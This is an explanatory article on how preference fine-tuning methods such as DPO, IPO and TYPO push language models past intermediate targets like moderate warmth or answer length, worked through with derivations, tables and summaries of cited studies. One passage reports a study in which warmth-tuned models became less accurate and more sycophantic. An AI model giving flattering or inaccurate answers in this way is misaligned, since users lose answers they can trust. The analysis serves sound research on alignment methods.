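# Controlling intermediate degrees of preference when language models are fine-tuned on preference data

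## What preference fine-tuning optimises, and what an intermediate degree is

Preference fine-tuning comes late in a language model's training, when the model already writes fluent answers and developers use comparisons to change which answers it tends to give. An annotator (a person or another model) marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like that one more probable. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a scoring model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) replaced both steps with a single loss computed on the comparisons, and many openly released models have since used this method, DPO, or a variant.

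Suppose a developer wants replies that are warm but not gushing. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* gives two replies to a request for job-interview tips. The less warm one begins "Preparation should include company research", and the warmer one begins "You've got this." An annotator who wants moderate warmth would pick the warmer reply, and so would an annotator who wants as much warmth as possible. Because both give the same label, no training algorithm can tell from that label which annotator it came from. Adding a third, gushing reply full of exclamation marks doesn't help if the labelling rule is "warmer is better", because annotators following that rule would pick the gushing reply over the warm one.

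The ChatGPT setting that those examples illustrate has the same shape. Users can choose more, less or default, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported in December 2025, which gives a direction from wherever the default happens to be. (It is a product setting, and tells us nothing about how OpenAI trains.)

Comparisons can express a middle level. If annotators prefer warm responses to both neutral and gushing ones, the scores fitted to those comparisons will be highest for warm responses. But this requires collecting pairs on both sides of the target and judging them with the target in mind.

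### The reward and the penalty

A *policy* is the language model seen as a probability distribution, where π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a frozen copy from before preference training. A *preference pair* is a prompt with two answers, the chosen one y_w and the rejected one y_l. A *reward* r(x, y) is a number that scores an answer.

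The usual bridge between rewards and labels is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which makes the chance of preferring one answer a logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the neutral, warm and gushing replies have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the model predicts that annotators will prefer warm to neutral 73% of the time and gushing to neutral 88% of the time. Adding 100 to all three rewards changes neither figure, because only the differences between rewards count. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) list this dependence on differences as one of the model's two main assumptions, along with transitive preferences, and argue that real annotators violate both. The dependence on differences matters more here because it means the reward scale has no fixed zero and no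 point that means "enough".

In RLHF the developer fits r to the labels by maximum likelihood and then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The expectation is the average reward of the answers that the policy gives. The *KL divergence* is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those answers, and it measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement. Raheja and Pochhi note that without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety.

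This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

π* multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Substituting the definition of π* turns the objective, for a fixed prompt, into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the best π is π*. Lambert works through this derivation line by line in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with a Lagrange multiplier instead, and describes it as an exponential tilting of the base policy by the reward.

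An invented example shows how the tilting affects a preference for moderation. The reference model gives the neutral reply 50% of the time, the warm one 40% and the gushing one 10%. The rewards are still 0, 1 and 2, and the replies score 0, 5 and 10 on a ten-point scale of warmth.

| β | Neutral | Warm | Gushing | Average warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 50% | 40% | 10% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 35% | 46% | 19% | 4.2 |
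| 1.24 | 26% | 47% | 26% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 21% | 47% | 32% | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 33% | 61% | 7.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 7% | 93% | 9.6 |

Average warmth rises steadily as β falls, so a developer can choose a β that gives an average of 5.0. But the share of warm replies starts at 40%, peaks at about 47% and then falls sharply. No value of β can raise it further, because the reward ranks gushing replies above warm ones and β only sets how strongly that ranking reweights the reference probabilities. The share would be much higher with a reference model that already wrote warm replies 90% of the time, but because of the reference model rather than the fine-tuning.

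If the reference model gives every answer some probability, the penalty guarantees that the optimum does too, a result that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a corollary. The neutral reply therefore keeps a probability of 0.2% in the last row. This rules out total collapse but does not guarantee moderation. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the maximisation of expected reward, which the KL term only opposes and does so only with careful tuning. The table also takes the rewards as fixed, whereas in training they come from the labels. When all the labels agree, the fitted reward gap can grow until the penalty barely restrains the model.

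### From the solution to the DPO loss

DPO runs the solution backwards. Take logarithms and rearrange, and the reward appears as a function of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a real language model. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the Z(x) terms cancel. Put the trainable policy π_θ in place of π*, ask for the parameters that make the recorded labels most likely, and the DPO loss follows:

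$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) acts as an *implicit reward*, which is higher the more the policy has raised an answer's probability above the reference model's. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Each gradient step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down. Rafailov and colleagues show that the step is weighted most heavily towards pairs whose rejected answer has the higher implicit reward. They also tried a naive version without the weighting, which could make the language model degenerate.

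This loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Lambert points out that it can therefore fall while the chosen answer becomes *less* probable, provided that the rejected answer's probability drops faster. The lost probability must go to other answers. In the interview example, some could go to the gushing reply, which isn't in a pair made up of a neutral and a warm reply. That is a guess about an invented case, but in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* Lambert mentions research suggesting that the displaced probability does go to behaviour the pairs don't address, and adds that the practical effect isn't well understood.

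β plays the same role in DPO as in reinforcement learning. A large value keeps the policy near the reference model, and a small one lets it move far. The methods differ in when the developer can intervene. A reinforcement-learning run samples new answers during training, and some runs also adjust the penalty as they proceed. DPO trains the policy towards the single optimum that the dataset and the chosen β imply.

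### Three meanings of "intermediate"

People who ask for a moderate amount of some quality may want every answer to show a medium level, or they may accept answers that vary as long as the average is medium. Or they may have two objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and want neither sacrificed to the other. Papers on controllable generation use similar words for all three, but a method that achieves one can fail at another.

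Two models can both average 5, the developer's target on the ten-point warmth scale, when one gives ten replies that all score 5 and the other gives five replies that score 0 and five that score 10. Only the first model gives users the warmth the developer wanted. Its typical distance from the target is 0, compared with 5 for the second model. The tuned policy in the table, at β = 1.24, also averages 5, with a typical distance of 2.6.

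*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) formalises the distinction. A *pointwise* constraint applies to each text, for example that every text must be about sports, while a *distributional* constraint applies to the average across texts, for example that half of them must mention a female character. An average suits the second example because the goal is a proportion across texts. An intermediate degree of warmth or length should instead hold in each reply, because a user reads one reply at a time.

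For the distributional case, *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) explains that, among all distributions with the required average, the one closest to the original model in KL divergence is the original multiplied by exp(λ · feature), with λ chosen to produce that average. If the feature is the reward and λ is 1/β, this is the KL-regularised optimum again. A developer who tunes β until average warmth reaches 5 has therefore found the optimal solution to the distributional problem, but the average doesn't show whether individual replies are moderate.

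Fine-tuning often involves a compromise between objectives because improving one quality often worsens another. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote real chatbot replies in a warmer style meant to preserve their content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites using supervised training, without preference pairs. They define warmth as the degree to which outputs lead users to infer good intentions, and score it with a metric that compares language typical of cooperative relationships (a friend, a mentor) with language typical of distant ones (a stranger, an examiner). The warm models' error rates on factual questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 when the user's message also expressed sadness. When the team fine-tuned three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations,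 the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, so fine-tuning in general is unlikely to explain the warm models' errors.

Their main comparison is between each original model and a version fine-tuned for two passes through the data. It shows that warmth reduced accuracy in the fine-tuned version, but not whether half the increase in warmth would bring half the loss in accuracy, nearly all of it, or almost none.

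The standard way to handle two objectives is a *weighted sum*. With rewards r₁ and r₂, the developer picks a weight w between 0 and 1 and trains on w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₂. A version of DPO does the same with preference pairs. The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes at which neither objective can improve without the other getting worse, and developers hope that moving w from 0 to 1 traces it out. The weight alone does not set a level, because multiplying r₁ by ten makes w = 0.5 describe quite a different compromise. Some compromises are also unreachable. Suppose that three answers score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on helpfulness and harmlessness. The third is the only balanced answer, and neither of the others beats it on both objectives. Yet with no KL penalty a weighted sum never selects it, since one of the extremes always scores at least 5 against its 4. A policy that alternates between the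 extremes averages (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives, but each user still gets an answer that scores zero on one of them. The difference between a medium answer and a medium average therefore matters for the third meaning too, and a front drawn from averages hides it.

### Measuring controllability

To measure *controllability*, an evaluator repeatedly requests a level of an attribute, scores the attribute in the model's answers, and records the difference between the score and the requested level. For a perfectly controllable model, the difference would be zero at every level.

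Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, did this for text rewriting, with reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary diversity and length each scaled from 0 to 1. They split the error into *miscalibration*, meaning too much or too little change in the requested direction, and *side effects*, meaning change in directions that were not requested. The median error of Llama-3.3, the largest model in their main comparison, was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for a baseline that picked levels at random. The prompts probably caused some of that error, because they conveyed the requested amount with words like "slightly" and "much", and a model's "slightly" may not match the evaluator's. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024) reports a related problem, that a fixed set of degree phrases, such as "a little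 bit", matched the requested intensities much worse than phrases chosen for each case.

Chang and colleagues contrast their distance with ranking accuracy, a common kind of score in preference learning that checks only whether the better of two answers received the higher reward. If the warmer answer is always labelled better, a reward model that scores gushing answers above warm ones and warm ones above neutral ones has perfect ranking accuracy, and the calculation doesn't use the developer's target of 5.

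## Two answers and one label: why DPO can run to an extreme

The KL penalty is meant to keep a trained policy near its reference model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two answers in which the penalty has no effect.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and every annotator prefers the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first answer's chance of winning approaches 1 as the reward gap grows, but no finite gap makes it exactly 1, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. With an infinite gap, the optimal policy gives the second answer zero probability, whatever the value of β.

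The penalty weakens gradually as annotators approach unanimity. If they prefer the first answer with probability p, the reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)), and the optimal policy's odds are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference model gives each answer half the time, the trained policy gives the first answer this often:

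| Annotators who prefer the first answer | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 67% | 57% |
| 99% | 99% | 91% | 71% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 97% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Part of the problem, as Azar and colleagues point out, is that the reward grows very quickly as an answer's win rate approaches 100%. Raising the win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 91%.

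A small sample of annotators will often agree completely even when the wider population doesn't. If 80% of annotators prefer the first answer, three of them will all choose it about half the time, and five about a third of the time. A single label can't show any disagreement, and one time in five it will be for the answer that most annotators like less. In the interview example from the previous section, a single label for the warm reply over the neutral one could have come from a population that slightly prefers the warm reply or from one that can't stand the neutral reply. DPO's optimum is the same in both cases, and it suits the second population.

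### Why a learned reward model softens the effect

RLHF also fits Bradley–Terry rewards to the labels, so in theory it has the same problem. Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is less severe in practice because developers never fit the reward model perfectly. They regularise it and train it for a limited time, so the reward gap between the two answers stays finite, whereas a perfect fit would make it infinite. The reinforcement-learning stage divides this finite gap by β, so β again affects the result. If reward training stops at a gap of 3, which corresponds to a 95% preference, the losing answer keeps 5% of the probability at β = 1 and 27% at β = 3 (again starting from equal shares).

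DPO's reward is the policy's own log-ratio, so widening the reward gap and moving the policy are the same operation, and there is no separate stage in which the gap can settle. The loss on a pair is log(1 + exp(−βh)), where h is how much training has raised the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. For any β, the loss keeps falling as h grows.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, restore the reward-modelling stage that DPO skips. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train the policy so that its implicit reward gaps match the reward model's, penalizing the squared difference. Any reward model with finite outputs rules out the zero-probability solution. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as DPO and IPO (described below) on unbiased preference data.

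A finite gap may still be the wrong size. Whether the reward model stops at 3 or at 6 depends on its regularisation and training time, and the developer can't tell from a single label which is closer to how strongly annotators feel.

### IPO and its finite target

Azar and colleagues proposed a different remedy, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO). They attribute DPO's problem to its conversion of win rates into log-odds, which have no upper limit. IPO instead uses the win rate itself as an answer's reward, meaning the chance that it beats an answer drawn at random from the distribution that supplied the training pairs. The KL penalty stays the same.

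In the two-answer example, the first answer always beats the second and ties with itself, so it wins 3/4 of the time against a random opponent, while the second wins 1/4. The reward gap is therefore 1/2, and a policy that starts from equal shares ends up choosing the first answer with probability σ(1/(2β)). This probability is 99% at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 0.5 and 52% at β = 5, so β now controls how far the policy moves even when the labels are unanimous.

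The loss that achieves this needs no win rates, only the labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right], \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Each comparison enters the derivation twice, once as a win with a target of 1/β and once as a loss with a target of 0. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest when h is halfway between the targets, at 1/(2β). Unlike DPO's loss, this one rises again if h goes past that value.

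IPO also limits the damage from small samples. Suppose again that 80% of annotators prefer the first answer. A model trained with IPO at β = 1 gives that answer 57% of the time if there are many labels, and 62% if there is a single label in its favour. With DPO at β = 1, the model gives it 80% of the time with many labels and 100% with one. The two methods measure reward on different scales, so the same β does not mean the same strength. The useful comparison is how much each method's result changes when the developer has only one label. However, IPO gives every singly labelled pair the same target, so a pair of neutral and warm replies gets the same margin as a pair of neutral and gushing ones, unless the labels also record how strong the preference was.

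Azar and colleagues tested both methods on policies that choose among three answers without any prompt. The main experiment used three comparisons: a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. They varied β and trained for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds per setting. DPO always ended with all the probability on a. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large and moved towards a as β shrank.

They also report that DPO reduces an answer's probability to zero if the answer never wins a comparison. The dataset printed for that experiment contains only a beating b and b beating a. The third answer's probability does not enter the DPO loss on those pairs, so the pairs can't have produced the result. The claim does hold for an answer that appears in the data and only loses, which happens often when a dataset is small and the number of possible answers is very large. In a final experiment, with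 four answers and win rates between 1% and 99%, DPO again failed to stay near a uniform reference under strong regularisation. This is harder to explain, because win rates short of 100% imply finite rewards, and a large enough β should then keep the optimum close to the reference. Perhaps the training labels were a small sample in which some pairs were unanimous by chance.

### The two ends of the β scale

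Even when the labels include disagreement and β does work, what it moves the policy towards is the single most preferred answer. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, compared this with another possible destination, the policy whose probabilities match human preferences. If annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ 75% of the time, this policy gives y₁ three times as often as y₂. In general it satisfies

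$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_1)+\pi^*(y_2)}$$

(This π* is different from the KL-regularised optimum that had the same symbol above.) A training method meets Hu and colleagues' *strong interpolation criterion* if its optimum approaches the reference model at one end of the trade-off coefficient's range and this preference-matching policy at the other, with a blend of the two in between. It meets the *weak interpolation criterion* if, at the second end, its optimum instead approaches a policy that always gives the most preferred answer. Hu and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO meet only the weak criterion. Both losses depend on the policy only through a difference between the two answers' probability ratios, and the same paper proves that no loss of this form can meet the strong criterion.

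In their test case, the preference-matching policy gives three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With a uniform reference, DPO's optimum happens to equal that policy at β = 1. Smaller values of β shift the optimum toward the first answer, to 78%, 20% and 2% at β = 0.5 and to 99.9% for the first answer at β = 0.1. With most other references, no value of β gives 60/30/10.

DPO can also make a model worse on prompts where the reference model is already right. Suppose the reference model gives two answers 80% and 20% of the time, and annotators also split 80 to 20. A developer would want training to leave these shares unchanged. DPO at β = 1 multiplies the reference odds of 4 to 1 by the preference odds of 4 to 1, which raises the first answer's share to 94%. In the same paper, Hu and colleagues prove that any loss in this family that improves the policy on prompts where the reference is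 poor must worsen it on prompts where the reference is ideal. This is a serious drawback for a developer whose model already has the right warmth on half its prompts.

The result about DPO holds only if every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Many public datasets have two answers per prompt and one label, so every observed preference is 0 or 1. In that case IPO still meets the weak criterion, but DPO doesn't, because its optimum doesn't depend on the reference model at any finite β above zero.

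Their own loss, TYPO, separates the two goals:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TYPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term fits the policy's own odds to the labels, and with enough labels it is lowest at the preference-matching policy. The second term pulls the policy towards the reference model. It is a KL divergence in the opposite direction from the usual one, so it becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to an answer that the reference model would give. This stops the policy from giving the winner all the probability when there is only one label. With two answers and a uniform reference, the winner's best share is (2 + λ)/(2 + 2λ), which is 95% at λ = 0.1 and 75% at λ = 1.

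In simulations on the 60/30/10 case with a very small λ of 0.00001, TYPO converged close to those percentages, while DPO, IPO and another DPO variant put all the probability on the first answer. In a second simulation with one good prompt and one bad one, only TYPO improved performance on the bad prompt while preserving it on the good one.

In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) kept this loss and added a second, which trains the policy's preference for the winner towards a weighted average of the reference model's preference and the label. With one label and a uniform reference, the winner's share is 1 − λ/2, where λ is the weight on the reference, between 0 and 1. When they varied λ in the three-answer simulation, only the new approach moved smoothly from the preference-matching policy to the reference. They also trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language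 model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and on IMDb film reviews. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the dataset's chosen answers, and both new losses had higher win rates than DPO and IPO. Win rates don't measure whether a language model reproduces the annotators' split, which the team established only in the simulations.

### Three levels and a steadily rising reward

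A model can match the annotators' preferences without being moderate. Suppose answers have three levels of some quality, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for levels 1, 2 and 3. The developer wants level 2.

| Reference model (levels 1, 2, 3) | β | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 1 | 0.09 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| uniform | 0.25 | about 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.6, 0.35, 0.05 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
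| 0.6, 0.35, 0.05 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.6, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.25 | about 0 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

With a uniform reference, level 3 is always exp(1/β) times as likely as level 2, so the middle level is never the most likely. Its probability is close to one third when β is very large and falls as β decreases.

If the reference model strongly favours level 1, the middle level's share rises and then falls as β decreases, like the warm reply's share in the previous section. The middle level is the most common for β between about 0.51 and 1.86, and its share peaks at just over 50% near β = 0.8.

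When rewards are evenly spaced, changing β doesn't affect the ratio of the middle level's squared probability to the product of the other two. The reference model's probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05 give a ratio of 0.35²/(0.6 × 0.05), or about 4.1. Training multiplies level 2 by exp(1/β) and level 3 by exp(2/β), and these factors cancel, so the ratio is still 4.1 at every β. For a uniform reference it is always 1. Changing β can therefore shift probability along the scale but can't concentrate it in the middle. The middle level can become the most likely only if the reference model's ratio is already above 1. A reward that peaked at level 2 would remove this restriction, but "higher is better" labels don't produce one.

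IPO and TYPO have the same limitation. If each pair of levels has one label and the higher level always wins, IPO's rewards are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, which are also evenly spaced. With a uniform reference and β = 1/3, IPO's optimum is the first row of the table. Its finite margin prevents the collapse onto level 3 at moderate β but doesn't change which level is most likely. The first row is also the preference-matching policy for these rewards. With enough labels and a uniform reference as the starting point, TYPO would therefore approach but not exceed 66.5% for level 3 as λ shrinks. This usefully limits overshooting, but two-thirds of the answers would still be at the level the developer didn't want.

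### What β and early stopping can set

When labels are unanimous, DPO's optimum is an extreme that doesn't depend on β. Changing β still makes a difference in practice because training stops before it reaches that optimum. Fisch and colleagues note that β can slow the approach to this degenerate solution but can't change the solution itself.

The loss formula shows how β and the stopping point together determine the winner's share. If a developer stops DPO when the loss on a unanimous two-answer prompt has fallen to 0.1, βh is about 2.25, so the log-odds have moved by 2.25/β. Starting from equal shares, the winner's share is then 76% at β = 2, 90% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.5. Stopping at a loss of 0.01 would make all three shares higher. The label is the same in every case, so the differences come from the developer's settings.

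In the three-level example, stopping early has the same effect as choosing a value of β. Suppose each level has its own adjustable score, and DPO trains on one unanimous label per pair, using all three pairs at every step. Level 3 wins both its comparisons and level 1 loses both, so level 3's score rises by as much as level 1's falls. Level 2 wins one and loses one, and the two updates cancel. The scores therefore stay evenly spaced throughout training, and every stopping point gives the same probabilities as some value of β with rewards 0, 1 and 2. If the run starts from the uniform reference, level 2 is never the most probable. If it starts from probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05 for levels 1, 2 and 3, level 2 is the most probable for part of the run, and the developer has to stop during that part to keep it so.

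So a developer can use β, the stopping point or both to set the strength of the change. They can sample and score answers from several checkpoints, then pick the checkpoint whose average level is closest to the target. But neither setting puts the target into the training signal. If the developer trains for longer or gets more consistent labels, the same β will give a different level. And if the reference model rarely writes at the middle level, no checkpoint in the example will write at that level most of the time.

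Early stopping causes problems of its own in a larger model. Fisch and colleagues analysed a simplified language model that generates each word independently of the others. In that model, DPO lowers the probability of the preferred answer fastest when the two answers are nearly alike, and shifts probability towards strings that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the preferred answer. If a warm reply and a neutral one differed mainly by an exclamation mark, DPO would shift probability towards a string of exclamation marks. A developer who stops early enough to avoid this on similar pairs will undertrain on pairs that differ more. Real language models take context into account, so the analysis shows a mechanism but doesn't predict how quickly they would degrade.

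The same paper proves a more general result. When each answer appears in only one pair and the policy is flexible enough, the DPO loss reaches its minimum as soon as every rejected answer has probability zero and every chosen answer has a probability above zero, however small. Nearly all of the probability can therefore move to answers outside the pairs, which is the shift Lambert mentions. The two-answer example doesn't show this problem because any probability the rejected answer loses must go to the chosen one.

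Hu and colleagues add that DPO and RLHF are no longer equivalent when training stops early, because the derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can take any form and that training finds the exact optimum. In a three-answer simulation, they added the same weight-decay penalty to both methods to imitate the constraints of real training. The two solutions agreed almost perfectly without the penalty but moved far apart as it grew. Outside symmetrical cases like the three-level example, a developer can't assume that a DPO run stopped early matches the RLHF optimum for the β they chose or any other.

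### Shared parameters and the choice of pairs

The calculations above assume that each answer's probability can change freely. A language model computes all of them from the same parameters, so a step that raises one answer's probability changes others too. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that sharing parameters in this way can reverse the result. When no setting of the parameters reproduces the true rewards, DPO finds the closest available approximation, and which approximation is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

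Their example has three answers with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter θ. The probabilities are proportional to exp(−θ) for the best answer, exp(θ) for the second-best and 1 for the worst, so the policy can only make the second-best answer more likely by making the best less likely. All three are equally likely at the start, when θ = 0. If nearly all the comparisons are between the second-best answer and the worst, the second-best usually wins, and DPO raises θ to fit those labels. At β = 5, the probabilities become roughly 27% for the best answer, 40% for the second-best and 33% for the worst, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.94. If most of the comparisons were between the best and second-best answers, θ would fall and the best answer would become more likely.

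This is an exception to the claim that a steadily rising reward never favours the middle. But the middle answer wins here because the data are imbalanced and the policy is very restricted. A different mix of pairs would remove its lead. The failure is not a form of overfitting, since Gopalan and colleagues assume unlimited labels, with realistic disagreement, and exact optimisation. Their analysis also holds for large β, so stronger regularisation would not fix the problem.

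Their remedy, AuxDPO, gives each training answer an extra adjustable number that can account for the part of the reward the policy can't represent. A penalty keeps these numbers from changing what RLHF would have learned. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO, 32% after IPO and 39% after AuxDPO. This suggests that misspecification harms performance in practice, though the benchmark tests whether answers are correct and provides little evidence about control over their style.

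The choice of pairs can matter even when every answer has its own parameter. It doesn't matter for DPO if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the developer has enough labels, since the same rewards then fit every pair. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that it does matter for IPO, because an answer's reward is its win rate against the answers the developer sampled. In the earlier example of three levels with unanimous labels and a uniform reference, equal sampling gives level 3 a share of 66.5% at β = 1/3. If 70% of the sampled answers come from level 3, 20% from level 2 and 10% from level 1, its share rises to 70%. A model that already favours high levels will produce samples like these, and training on them makes it favour those levels more.

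Choosing different pairs would not make level 2 the favourite if the annotators' preferences satisfy a condition that Chen and colleagues call strong transitivity. This means that a preference between two distant levels is at least as strong as the preference between either of them and a level in between. "Warmer is better" labels would normally satisfy this. For such preferences, Chen and colleagues prove that IPO with a uniform reference ranks the answers in the annotators' order however the developer samples them. Without strong transitivity, sampling can change the ranking, and in some cases can push the best answer down to any place except last.

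Developers often repeat preference training, using the latest model both to generate new pairs and as the new reference. Each round then penalises only the distance from the previous round's model. In the two-answer example, IPO at β = 1 raises the winner's share from 50% to 62% in the first round. Each further round adds the same amount to the log-odds, so the share reaches 73% after two rounds and over 99% after ten, although β never changed. Chen and colleagues prove that when each round's model becomes the next reference, the policy ends up giving only the top answer if preferences satisfy a slightly stricter form of strong transitivity. Keeping part of the original reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still become very concentrated if β is small or most of the new pairs come from the current model.

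To check this on human data, they built 4,924 strongly transitive sets of preferences, each over four answers, from ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, and applied the IPO update 3,000 times. Variety fell almost to nothing as they made the updates more aggressive or tied the reference more closely to the current model. They iterated the formula for the optimum and did not train language models, so the experiment leaves out early stopping and shared parameters. They reached the same qualitative conclusions when they analyzed DPO. A developer who finds a β that gives the right level in one round should therefore measure the level again after the next round, or keep the original model as the reference throughout.

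## Answer length: a measurable quality that training overshoots

Overshoot is easier to detect in answer length than in warmth, because length can be counted, while warmth needs a scoring scheme. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO could double the length of a model's answers when the answers annotators chose were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected.

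They trained Pythia 2.8B on two sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and TL;DR, which contains short summaries of Reddit posts. In the dialogues, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. These gaps of 5% and 8% are small compared with the spread of lengths. In the dialogues, the standard deviation is about 74 tokens.

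After training, the models' answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data, and many had lengths that were rare in the data. Smaller values of β gave longer answers. In a dialogue run at β = 0.1, answers grew to almost twice the length of the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

Later studies mostly found lengthening too, though often less of it. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that DPO on UltraFeedback lengthened six newer models' answers to general instructions by 8% to 41%. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) also found lengthening in models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters trained on MultiPref, a dataset of human judgments. But *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that DPO shortened answers on Arena-Hard, a set of challenging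 user questions, from 1,254 tokens to 921 for one starting model and from 580 to 533 for another.

### A penalty on every token

The remedy that Park and colleagues propose, length-regularised DPO or R-DPO, changes the reinforcement-learning objective from which DPO comes. They subtract α|y| from the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and α is the penalty per token. (This is a simple case of combining two objectives, quality and brevity.) The optimal policy has the same form as before, with r(x, y) − α|y| in place of r(x, y). Solving for the reward gives the ordinary DPO expression plus a length term:

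$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$$

As in ordinary DPO, Z(x) cancels. If u stands for the difference between the two implicit rewards in the DPO loss, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(u + \alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\big]$$

The plus sign is correct even though α is meant to discourage length. Training can't change the lengths of the two recorded answers, so when the chosen answer is longer, the length term accounts for part of the label in advance and leaves less for the policy to learn.

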